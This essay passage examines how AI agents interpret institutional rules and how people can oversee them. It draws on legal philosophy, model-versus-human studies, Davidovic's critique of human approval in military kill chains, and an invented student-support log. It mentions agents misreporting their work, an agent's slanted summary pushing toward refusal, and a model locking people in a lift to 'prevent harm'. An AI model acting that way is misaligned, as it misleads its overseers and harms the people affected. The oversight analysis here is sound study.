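The argument implies a limit to what a university can achieve by giving its agent longer instructions, but it doesn't show that only people can have the talent. Language models learn from an enormous number of examples, which is closer to the practice Kant had in mind than to memorising a rulebook.

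### Hart, Fuller and Gadamer

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1958, and again in *The Concept of Law* (1961), that general words have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. A rule against vehicles in the park clearly applies to cars, but perhaps not to roller skates. Hart called this open texture. It comes partly from language and partly from rule-makers, who can't foresee every combination of facts or know in advance what they would want in each. A student's mother is clearly "close family", for example, but the neighbour is a doubtful case at best. In doubtful cases, an official has to choose between competing considerations.

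Lon Fuller replied that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. Veterans might want to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful whether the rule forbids it. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One man dozes upright while waiting for a late train, and another settles down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. Only the first man breaks the letter of the rule, though its makers were surely thinking of the second. The university's rule has the same problem. A student whose father has died qualifies even if she hardly knew him and needs no extra time. Hart later accepted that an obvious purpose can help determine what a rule covers.

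The disagreement between Hart and Fuller affects how an office should use an agent. On Hart's original view, the agent could decide core cases alone and pass fringe cases to an officer, as long as it could tell the two apart. If Fuller is right, the agent needs some grasp of the rule's purpose even to recognise a core case.

Hans-Georg Gadamer went further in *Truth and Method* (1960), arguing that applying a text is part of understanding it, not a separate step afterwards. The office works out what "close family" means partly by deciding whether it includes the neighbour. Gadamer's model was the judge, who adds to the law by applying it and has to obey it like everyone else. On this view, an agent that decides the neighbour's case also shapes what the rule means for the next student, whose best friend has died.

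The five philosophers' arguments show that a rule can't determine its own application, but they leave open whether a machine could determine it. *The Judge Variable* (2025), a study of how far court decisions depend on who is judging, infers from open texture that rules need a human to decide when they apply, which none of the five arguments establishes.

### How models compare with ordinary people

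Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested whether models respond to a rule's purpose as well as its wording. In one set of cases, a restaurant bans dogs to stop pets disturbing its customers. A blind man who enters with a well-trained guide dog violates only the rule's wording, while someone who brings a badly behaved monkey defeats only its purpose. The researchers asked 115 people and four models to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the person had broken the rule. Some of the cases were already on the web, but the researchers wrote the others after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised those.

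Wording and purpose both affected every model's ratings, as they did people's. People unexpectedly gave the wording slightly less weight in the new cases, and so did all four models. In a second experiment with newer and cheaper models, the researchers varied the instructions and reversed the rating scale. The correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was at least 0.775, with a median of about 0.91.

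People also disagreed with one another more than a model disagreed with itself. In the first experiment, the typical spread of people's ratings of a case was 1.16 points, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 for the models, although the difference was statistically clear for only two of the four models. An agent might therefore treat students more consistently than a group of officers would, but it might also give one confident answer about the neighbour when reasonable people are divided. The study stated the rule's purpose with each case, whereas a rule that mentions only "close family" leaves the agent to guess its purpose.

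Models do less well in studies of what words ordinarily mean, which matters in court because many judges interpret legal texts by their ordinary meaning. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a federal appeals judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful, though the case was decided on other grounds. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' answers to such questions changed depending on how the questions were asked, and correlated only moderately at best with human answers.

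Asking one model what a word such as "family" means is about as informative as asking one person, because individual people are also poor guides to what most people mean. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) discusses a study that asked questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. The typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points away from the average human answer, and three models' answers were 19.7 to 24.1 points away.

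### How models compare with judges and lawyers

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The materials varied in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent. The judges were more easily swayed by legally irrelevant facts, which could be a sign of either fallibility or wisdom, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*.

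Posner and Saran prefer the second interpretation. In a passage quoted by Norton, an American bankruptcy judge, they argue that judges are able to depart from a rule when following it would have bad results. They also observe that GPT-4o decided much as law students had, and conclude that it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals are. That conclusion assumes that the professionals' departures from precedent were improvements, which is the point in dispute. In the neighbour's case, unlike the war crimes appeal, the fact that arouses sympathy (that she brought the student up) is also relevant to the rule's purpose.

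The Polish study *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave several models the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models were right on 72% of factual matters but on less than 40% of the legal reasoning. GPT-4.1, one of the most advanced models tested, wrote drafts in the format and tone of real judgments, and the examiners warned that a draft "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Models have since improved so much that the percentages are probably out of date, but the warning may still apply, because an officer who skims a well-written refusal can easily miss a bad reading of the rule.

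*JusticeAxis* (2026) describes two opposite errors in legal judgement, rigid rule-following and discretion with no basis in the law. It scores models on criminal cases against three reference answers written by lawyers. An agent makes the first error if it refuses the student simply because a neighbour isn't family, and the second if it gives ten days to anyone who sends a sad letter. The university could build a small version of this test by having three officers separately decide the same past requests and give their reasons. If the officers disagreed about neighbours, the office would know it needed to discuss the rule before any agent applied it.

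### Claude's constitution

Some developers now rely less on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave, and the company uses it to train them. Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules are predictable, make violations easy to identify, and are harder for a manipulative user to get round. It favours rules where errors would be severe or where a model's judgement might not be reliable enough. Elsewhere it mostly explains its reasons and wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to work out the rules for itself.

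One of Anthropic's reasons is that narrow training can have broad effects. If it trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, Claude might generalise that it cares more about covering itself than about meeting people's needs. A student-support agent trained to ask every bereaved student for a death certificate might generalise in the same way.

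The constitution's treatment of unclear instructions is close to Aristotle's equity. In one of its examples, a company tells Claude to reply only in formal English, and a customer writes in French. The company may have wanted formality and forgotten about other languages, or it may have wanted English even for customers who write in another language. Claude should consider which is more plausible and, if nothing in its instructions helps, might reply formally in both languages. The student-support agent can't both grant and refuse ten days, but it could grant the two days that any first request gets and refer the rest to an officer.

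The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* notes that many parts of the constitution offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, though the constitution also gives definitions, ranked priorities and many examples. If Kant was right, the examples are especially important, because further principles would also need interpreting.

The constitution is evidence of what Anthropic is aiming for, though the company says that Claude may not always live up to it. The constitution also means that the developer's training influences how an agent interprets a deployer's unclear rule. A university that wants its own purposes to prevail should state them, for example by adding that the ten days are for students who have lost someone who cared for them as a parent would.

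### Stake, standing and precedent

Critics can agree that a model interprets rules fluently and still object to letting it decide. The Polish examiners said models lack the empathy and ethical responsibility that legal decisions require, and Smith similarly reserved judgement for those with ethical commitments. Legal Tech Monitor (2026) reports that Judge Edith Jones, writing for an American appeals court, quoted a senator's statement that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". Even *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which proposes using models to check whether judges' decisions fit earlier cases, accepts that there may be "representational or humanistic reasons" to keep human judges. Three such reasons would apply to the neighbour's case.

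The agent has no stake in the outcome, whereas an officer can regret a bad refusal and may meet the student in the corridor the next day. Having a stake in this sense doesn't mean gaining or losing by the result, which would disqualify a judge. Caring about the result may make officers more careful, but it may also make them favour students they like, so the claim that it makes decisions more accurate needs testing. If the objection is instead about what a grieving student is owed, it resembles Weizenbaum's argument.

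The agent also has no standing in the institution. The head of student services can authorise it to grant extensions. But if Gadamer is right, each hard case also changes the rule a little, so someone with authority should know about the change and be able to reverse it, as with the agent's aims.

Finally, the agent has no duty to answer for the precedent it sets. An officer who grants the neighbour's case may have to explain next week why a student who lost her best friend gets less. Giving the agent a list of earlier decisions to follow could make it more consistent, but it may then repeat a bad precedent indefinitely, and the company may replace the model before anyone complains. Someone at the university has to justify treating the two cases differently, or admit that the distinction was wrong.

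None of the three objections rules out letting the agent draft an interpretation for an officer to adopt. How much the officer's approval would then matter depends on what the agent has already decided.

### Davidovic on military agents

An agent that handles a request interprets the facts as well as the rule, and it chooses which facts to look for. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) that this can leave a person who decides later with almost nothing of substance to decide. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Davidovic focuses on agents that combine sensor readings, intercepted messages and patrol reports into a single picture of the battlefield. It is unclear how much armies already use language models for this, but in January 2026 the American defence department announced plans to develop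 agents for battle management.

Davidovic identifies four features that make such agents useful and also move decisions away from people. The examples from a benefits office are invented.

| Feature | On the battlefield | In a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | The agent sends another sensor to look instead of asking the operator | The agent requests more bank statements instead of asking the claimant |
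| Interpretation | It treats conflicting vehicle counts as a significant sign | It treats a sister's monthly payments as undeclared income |
| Pursuit of goals | It breaks "maintain air superiority" into smaller aims and reorders them | It turns "reduce overpayments" into a search for irregular income |
| Memory | It raises a threat level because a similar pattern came before an ambush | It ranks a claim as risky because a similar one was fraudulent |

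A rule about when to consult a person doesn't fully solve the problem, because a language model may have to interpret that rule too, for instance by deciding whether it is confident enough to proceed.

Participants in international talks on autonomous weapons have repeatedly called for human judgement without agreeing on what it involves. Davidovic proposes that, at a minimum, a person's judgement must be a key part of what explains and justifies the outcome. The way data were combined will often explain why an army attacked one truck and spared another. If an agent combined the data, the officer who approved the attack judged a picture that the agent had already interpreted. Davidovic concludes that no army can justifiably use these agents to combine data or manage battles in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future, though this conclusion doesn't cover every military use of AI.

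One of the three objections Davidovic considers is that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic replies that an agent that revises its own plans can move so far from its designers' and commanders' intentions that those intentions no longer explain what happened. Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic thinks there is too much data for people to do this unaided, so they would need a second AI system, which would itself interpret what the first one did. Davidovic leaves open whether supervision at that distance is good enough.

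The last objection is that a person still makes the final decision to attack. Davidovic answers with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges the suspect, who is innocent. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission is the main explanation for the mistake.

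The analogy is persuasive when the missing evidence would have changed the decision. It doesn't show that selecting evidence always makes the later decision meaningless, and prosecutors can ask to see the file. Commanders have long depended on analysts to filter the information that reaches them. Davidovic could answer that the analysts' judgement is human, so a person's reasoning still explains the attack. That is a good point about responsibility, but it gives no reason to think that agents filter evidence worse than analysts do.

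Davidovic regards a ban as unrealistic and instead recommends tougher testing, safeguards that don't depend on a language model's interpretation, and limits on how far a human decision may be from the outcome. Davidovic also advises governments to stop treating human approval as a central safeguard where it can't work, because nominal approval distracts from measures that might work.

### Hospitals and benefits offices

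Davidovic mentions one civilian parallel, a bank that combines a customer's transactions, location and credit history into a single estimate of fraud risk. The argument applies to other institutions to the extent that the person approving depends on the information the agent selected.

A hospital doctor can often avoid that dependence. If an agent's summary attributes a patient's chest pain to a strained muscle, the doctor can examine the patient and ask about symptoms the summary left out. A specialist who approves treatment plans from another building and sees only the summary is in the same position as the prosecutor.

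Officials in a benefits office are usually more like the specialist. Suppose the agent decides that the sister's payments are income, and searches for more signs of fraud instead of a record of the loan she was repaying. The official sees "undeclared income, six months" and approves a cut in benefits. Rereading 300 pages of bank statements at a minute a page would take five hours, so the official is unlikely to do it. But the office has time, which an army under fire may not, to write to the claimant before cutting anything and ask what the payments were. The answer brings in information that the agent didn't select. This protects claimants only if the letter names the payments, because they can't correct an interpretation they haven't seen.

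An officer can read the student's one-page letter in a minute, but reading it may not be enough. Suppose the agent checks the student's next of kin, finds her mother, labels the request "bereavement, not family" and checks no other records. The housing form from her first year, which names the neighbour as her emergency contact, stays in another system. To find out how often this happens, the office could give officers 50 old letters without the agent's labels and ask which records they would check. If they kept asking for the housing form, IT staff could program the software to fetch it for every bereavement request, however the agent labelled it.

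## What law, history, ethnography and literary study could add to oversight

Asking officers which records they would check is a small piece of ethnography, the study of how people live and work by spending time among them. Ethnography is an interpretive discipline, a field that studies meaning in context. Law, history and literary study also have methods for dealing with texts that are unclear, incomplete or slanted. An agent's instructions and records can have all of these faults, so the methods should be of some use. It is harder to say whether people trained in them would oversee agents better.

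### An invented log

Suppose the university instructs its student-support agent to grant extensions of up to ten days "if a close relative is seriously ill and the student provides evidence within a reasonable time", and to "consider earlier extensions". On Tuesday morning an officer opens this log.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| Monday 16:52 | Request received for ten days on an essay due Tuesday noon. Student writes that her father is in hospital. |
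| Monday 16:52 | Extensions register checked: two earlier extensions this year. |
| Monday 16:53 | Evidence requested by email. |
| Tuesday 09:00 | No reply received. Evidence check closed. |
| Tuesday 09:01 | Summary: Student claims family difficulties but failed to provide evidence despite being asked. This is her third request this year. Refusal recommended. |

Each entry is accurate as far as it goes, and an officer in a hurry would probably approve the refusal.

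### Legal interpretation

Lawyers learn to look for the different things a rule could mean before somebody relies on one of them. A lawyer who read the agent's instruction would ask how long a "reasonable time" is, whether a photograph of a hospital wristband counts as evidence, and whether "consider earlier extensions" means counting them against the student. The agent settled the first question by closing the check after 16 hours, most of them at night. It settled the third by citing the earlier extensions in support of a refusal, but the log does not record either decision as a choice between meanings.

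The head of student services could replace "reasonable time" with "three working days", or keep the flexible wording and let decisions in individual cases clarify it, as courts do. In common-law countries, an earlier decision binds later courts only where its reasons apply and the important facts are similar. An officer who granted this request would record the important facts (a father in hospital, an email sent one evening), the ruling (16 hours was too short) and the reason (people at a hospital bedside may not read email). If another student took three weeks to reply, an officer could see why the first decision didn't apply. A list of outcomes alone would show only that a student without evidence once got ten days.

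### Statutory construction for AI

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) treats the written principles that developers use to train models as if they were statutes. Its opening example is a lift that GPT-4 had to operate under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. After receiving news that a deadly virus had put the city in lockdown, the model locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe, which complied with the law on one reading of "harm".

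To find out how often readings of a rule differ, the researchers adapted 56 rules from an early constitution for Claude and had five other models judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half the conversations.

He and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the interpreters say that a reply complies with the rule and the others say that it doesn't, the entropy is

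H = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

This is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. If eleven out of twelve agree, it is about 0.41.

The researchers tried two remedies from law. The first was to tell the models how to interpret rules. They wrote 12 strategies based on legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly by its words or broadly in light of its purpose, and tested them on the five most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations. Models without a strategy disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five rules. Not every strategy helped, and only a few did for a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit.

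The second remedy was to rewrite the rules. One model simulated 12 interpreters, each with a different strategy, while a smaller model redrafted five rules to reduce disagreement among the interpreters. On conversations not used in the redrafting, average entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

This is a large improvement in consistency, but some of it may come from rules that require less. One of the original rules required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. The new version only forbids promoting or condoning them, so a reply that ignores the subject complies. Most of the seven people who checked the selected rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning. A university could make the same mistake by turning "help students whose relatives are ill" into "never refuse a student without first requesting evidence". Everyone could agree that the agent had followed the second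 rule even if the student in the log got no help.

He and his colleagues accept that consistent judgements may not match what the rule's author intended. Their interpreters were all models judging chats, so the results don't show that officers or agents would become more consistent. The university could still borrow the idea of comparing readings. It could run last term's requests through the agent twice, telling it to read the rules narrowly the first time and broadly the second, and send the head every request where the outcome changed.

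### Source criticism

Historians ask who produced a document, for whom and for what purpose, and what its author left out. In *The Historian's Craft* (1949), Marc Bloch distinguished accounts that people wrote to inform others, such as a general's memoirs, from traces that they left without meaning to, such as an army's receipts for bread. Historians often value traces more, because nobody shaped them to persuade a later reader.

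An agent's log mixes automatic records with the model's own testimony. The harness can record that a message went out at 16:53, but the model writes the summary, and coding agents' accounts of their work have not always matched what they did. IT staff could mark the source of each line so that an officer knows which ones are testimony.

A historian would also ask why the extensions register exists. Suppose the university set it up to tell lecturers when essays would arrive. It lists new dates but no reasons, and one of this student's two extensions went to her whole class after the library's computers failed. The register is therefore a poor guide to whether a student keeps asking for more time, even though it works well as a list of deadlines. "No reply received" may also be misleading, because the student wrote from a personal address and the agent sent its question to her university account.

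The sociologist Harold Garfinkel found many gaps in a psychiatric clinic's files when he tried to use them for research. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), he argued that there were good reasons for the gaps. Staff wrote for colleagues who knew the clinic and could fill in the rest. An AI agent that reads an office's old files faces the same difficulty, but it may not notice the gaps.

An officer who applies source criticism to every line will end up redoing the agent's work, so it makes sense to save it for the entries on which a refusal depends.

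### Ethnography

The anthropologist Julian Orr spent time with technicians who repaired photocopiers for Xerox. In *Talking about Machines* (1996), he describes how they dealt with difficult faults by swapping stories, and how much of their work the company's instructions left out.

An ethnographer who sat in the student-support office for a fortnight might notice something similar. When a student's parent is in hospital, officers grant two days immediately and ask for evidence afterwards. They call this stopping the clock. It isn't in the rules, and in the register it looks like any other two-day extension. Officers might not mention it in an interview, because they think of it as ordinary decency rather than procedure. If the agent's instructions had included it, the student would have had two more days by 16:53 on Monday, and the missing reply would have mattered much less on Tuesday.

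But the habits that an ethnographer uncovers aren't always good. Officers may stop the clock mainly for students they have met, or the practice may break a rule that their manager would feel obliged to enforce. Writing the practice down could extend the kindness to every student or end it. The office would need to agree with its officers beforehand on what the ethnographer may report to managers, or they will behave differently while the ethnographer is there.

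### Close reading

Literary scholars use close reading to study how a text's wording, order and tone affect its meaning. Close reading is harder than it sounds. In *Practical Criticism* (1929), the critic I. A. Richards reported that when he gave Cambridge students poems without the poets' names, many misunderstood even the plain sense.

In the agent's summary, the student "claims" something that she could simply have said. Her father's stay in hospital has become "family difficulties", which might mean an argument about the washing-up. "Failed to provide" turns a night's silence into a fault, and "despite being asked" makes it sound like defiance. Compare this version:

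*The student says her father is in hospital. The agent emailed her university account at 16:53 yesterday to request evidence and has had no reply. She has had two extensions this year. The agent has not checked the reasons for them.*

This version makes a refusal look premature. The office could require summaries to quote the student's own description of the problem and state what the agent hasn't checked. A summary can also be slanted in the student's favour, for example by calling someone "devastated" who only said they were busy. A reader who is looking for tone can find it anywhere, so before blaming the wording, an officer should check whether a neutral version would lead to a different decision.

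### The Doing AI Differently programme

The most organised attempt to bring these disciplines into AI is a programme led by the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Edinburgh and the UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council. Its white paper, *Doing AI Differently* (Hemment, Kommers and colleagues, July 2025), has more than 50 authors and argues that AI now produces texts and images whose meaning depends on context, that most systems are built on a few designs and so share the same blind spots, and that working with AI is changing how people think. It calls for scholars from the humanities, arts and qualitative social sciences to help design AI from the start, instead of criticising it afterwards.

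The white paper mentions agents only in passing. Its most relevant proposal is to fund five or six teams to build "human-AI ensembles", groups of people and AI systems that work together, including in high-stakes settings with several agents. The paper describes supervision as too narrow a role for people in such groups, but one of its examples is useful for oversight. Some hospitals use software that listens to consultations and writes them up, and the paper suggests letting patients review and annotate the transcripts. If the university had shown students the agent's summary before deciding, this student could have corrected "family difficulties" herself.

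*Doing AI Differently* offers little evidence that its approach works. It credits the competitive performance of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to humanities scholars on the company's technical teams. Hemment and Kommers, in *Why the Humanities must shape the future of AI*, say only that DeepSeek hired humanists to develop its models. Neither text compares the models with what DeepSeek's engineers would have built alone. The white paper also argued that similar designs were leading to stagnation, a claim that looks much weaker after the past year's progress. The argument about shared blind spots doesn't depend on that claim.

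The white paper estimates that its plans need £10–20 million over five years. Funding since then has been much smaller. UKRI's *Artificial intelligence humanities sandpits* invited researchers who had attended a workshop in Montreal in February 2026 to apply for up to five grants, with £780,000 for teams in the UK and CAD$1 million for those in Canada. SSHRC's *Artificial intelligence humanities sandpit*, a record from the Canadian funder, lists a grant of CAD$4,000 to support participation. Projects had to begin by October 2026 and may run into 2028, so it is too early to judge them. The call is for outputs such as new model tests, training methods and software components. It does not mention agents or oversight, though a project could still deal with them.

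*Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, develops part of the programme in more detail. It draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, to argue that tests of AI should run over several exchanges, include the people who use the system, and take account of cultural context. The paper discusses tests of models, not the supervision of agents, but one of its ideas applies to both. An interpreter moves back and forth between a part of a text and the whole, using each to correct their reading of the other. An officer could read one refusal alongside the others from that term, notice that many cite missing evidence, and then return to the first to see how long the student was given to supply it.

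Kommers and colleagues also view disagreement differently from the legal approach. They think several readings of a cultural work can be valid at once and that tests shouldn't force them into one, whereas He and colleagues mostly want to reduce disagreement, although they allow that ambiguity is sometimes useful. The office can't leave the matter open, because a student needs a single answer by noon. But it could record the dissenting officer's reasons along with the decision, as appeal courts do, which would help whoever next revises the rule.

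### Humanities in the loop

In *Putting Humanities in the Loop* (2026), a University of California Press interview, the literary scholar Lauren Goodlad adapts the phrase "human in the loop". Goodlad uses it to question whether large technology companies should determine the future of writing and education, a concern that has little to do with approving an agent's actions. Goodlad, who studies the nineteenth century, compares the AI industry with that period's monopolies, speculative booms and attempts to rank people's intelligence by statistics. Goodlad objects to the pressure to put AI into workplaces and classrooms first and fast, but accepts that finding patterns in carefully chosen data can be valuable for specific tasks, such as radiology.

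This bears on whether the office should have an agent at all, a decision made before any log exists. A historian could help by asking who proposed the agent and what problem it was meant to solve. But an officer can't use the comparison with railways and oil to decide whether this student should get ten days. Goodlad also contributed to the white paper, so the two sources aren't independent.

Irace (2026), in *AI Does Not Judge*, proposes what he calls epistemic archaeology, which treats a model's output as an artefact with layers left by the statistics of its training data and the cultures behind that data. When two models differ, Irace would treat the difference as a clue to what shaped each one, rather than average their answers or wait for them to agree. If a second model summarised the student's letter as "father in hospital, documents to follow", an officer would have a reason to open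 the letter. Agreement between the two models would prove little, because they may have learned the same habit from the same texts.

Irace writes about academic research and leaves procedures and experiments for later work. A model may give two different summaries of the same letter by chance, so the office would need to run each model several times before drawing conclusions from a difference between models. Irace also contrasts people, who can suspend judgement, with language models, which produce an output for every prompt. That contrast matters less for an agent that can respond with a referral to an officer.

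### Whether the training makes better overseers

None of these works tests whether people trained in the interpretive disciplines oversee AI better than other people. He et al. tested models, and the other works offer arguments and plans.

Research on a related skill gives some reason for doubt. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge the reliability of websites. The historians and students were often fooled by official-looking logos and domain names. The fact-checkers did better because they quickly left a site to find out what others said about it. Historians know to ask who produced a source, but many looked for the answer in the source itself. An officer could make the same mistake by studying the agent's summary for an hour instead of making a five-minute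 phone call to the student.

Subject knowledge may also matter more than skill in reading. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers fixed far more of the silent defects than beginners did. A literary scholar might notice the word "claims" at once but not know that officers usually stop the clock.

### Objections and replies

Applied to the log, the methods lead to specific changes, such as a time limit for evidence, labels on the lines that the model wrote, and a two-day extension before any questions. The objection that advice to attend to context is too vague to act on applies more to the programme documents, which seldom specify what an office should change.

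The methods are also slow. At 15 minutes per summary, closely reading the summaries of all 400 of the office's weekly requests would take 100 hours, which would use up most of the time the agent was supposed to save. Reading 20 would take five hours, and if the same loaded phrases kept appearing, one change to the agent's instructions could improve the other 380. Sampling works for recurring faults, but it doesn't help a student whose case goes wrong in a way nobody has seen before.

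Ethnography is the hardest of the four to scale, because studying one office teaches us little about the next. A university with 20 departments might have to choose two or three to study, and an agent that handles all 20 would then learn only the habits of those few.

A newer objection is that a model could apply the methods itself. He and colleagues already use models to interpret and redraft rules, and a second model could probably flag "failed to provide" in every summary cheaply. It would have more trouble noticing what officers do when they turn away from their screens. A university should therefore be more willing to automate the close reading than the fortnight of observation in the office.

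The people who recommend humanities expertise tend to be those who supply it. *Doing AI Differently* complains of the erosion of humanities funding and proposes joint academic posts and a requirement for humanities involvement in calls for AI research. Many of its measures of success count partnerships, publications and adoption, although some concern better performance. An interest in the conclusion doesn't make it false, just as Anthropic's interest in selling Claude Code doesn't invalidate its experiment with testers. But Anthropic did run an experiment, and until humanities researchers run their own, a university has no good reason to prefer a historian to an experienced officer as a reviewer.

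### A study that could settle the question

To test whether training in these disciplines improves oversight, researchers could recruit 110 student-support officers from several universities and randomly assign them to one of two training days. Half would practise legal interpretation, source criticism and close reading on old logs. The other half would study the office's rules and the agent's known mistakes, so that any advantage of the first group couldn't come just from having had a day's training. Random assignment would be more informative than comparing history graduates with engineers, because those groups differ in too many other ways.

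Each officer would then review 60 logs, 20 of which contain a planted fault, under the same time limit and with access to the letters and records. The methods should help officers find some faults, such as a slanted summary, but not others, such as a miscounted deadline. Where a request had no agreed right answer, the researchers would score whether the officer found the fault, for example that nobody had checked why the student had earlier extensions. They would also count how often officers objected to sound work. If the second group caught 45% of the faults and officers' underlying catch rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a study with 55 people in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point improvement.

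The researchers should repeat the test three months later with a fault in only one log in 50, because the training is of little use if the habit lasts only an afternoon. They should also give a language model the same logs and list of questions. If the model caught as many faults as the officers trained in the methods, with no more false alarms, the university could put the questions into its software and use the training day for something else.

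Ethnography needs a separate trial because it would improve the agent's instructions rather than the reviewer. An ethnographer could spend two weeks in each of six offices, chosen at random from twelve, before all twelve wrote their agents' instructions. The researchers would then give every agent the same kinds of past requests. Officers from other universities would judge the draft refusals without knowing which offices the ethnographer had visited. A trial of twelve offices would give only a rough answer, but it could show whether these visits uncover practices like stopping the clock often enough to be worth paying for.
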